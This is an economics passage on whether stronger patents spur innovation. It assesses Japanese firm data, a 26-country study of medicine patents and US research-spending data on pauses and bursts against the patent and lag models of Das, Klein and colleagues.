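Theorists often cite two studies on whether stronger patents speed up innovation. Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter (2001) studied 307 Japanese firms and found no increase in research spending or innovation that they could plausibly attribute to Japan's 1988 reform, which widened the scope of patents. Yi Qian (2007) studied 26 countries that introduced patents for medicines between 1978 and 2002. Patent protection alone did not stimulate domestic innovation, but innovation accelerated in countries that were richer, better educated and economically freer. Beyond a certain strength, further protection seemed to reduce innovation.

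The Japanese result fits the claim of Das and Klein that patent strength makes no difference when firms are equally able. Their model takes each firm's resources as fixed, however, so only the finding about innovation can test it, not the finding about spending. The result would look the same if Japanese firms had relied on secrecy or speed more than on patents, or if the reform had been too mild to matter.

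Qian finds that protection can be too strong, which resembles Das and Klein's argument that a strong patent keeps weaker firms on a risky method for too long. But Qian's national data on patents, research spending and exports do not show which method each firm used, so the harm could have a different cause, such as patents that block later research.

Neither study measures how much innovation would have been best. The lack of any increase after a reform would be good if firms had been doing too much research before it, and bad if they had been doing too little.

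### Pauses and bursts

The lag model also predicts that investment comes in waves when results take long to arrive. Klein and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and Zhang as evidence that research spending follows this pattern. Using annual data on US firms from 1968 to 2020, Wang and Zhang found periods of inaction followed by sharp increases in research spending. The other studies Klein and colleagues mention concern investment more broadly. In Norwegian data, for instance, 21 per cent of the observations show no spending on equipment.

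Such data are consistent with the model but also with other explanations. A firm that must pay a fixed cost whenever it starts a new programme will also bunch its spending, even if it has no rivals. Moreover, pauses in the model stop the whole field, whereas Wang and Zhang observe pauses within single firms, whose competitors may still be working.

A sharper test would use the length of the pauses. In the model, waves begin at intervals equal to the lag before results arrive. Firms should therefore show longer gaps between bursts in fields where results are slower, and competitors should pause at the same time. For medicines, the median time from the first human trial to approval is 7.3 years, though a firm learns a good deal from each phase. Even a clear pattern would not show how large the loss from this timing is.
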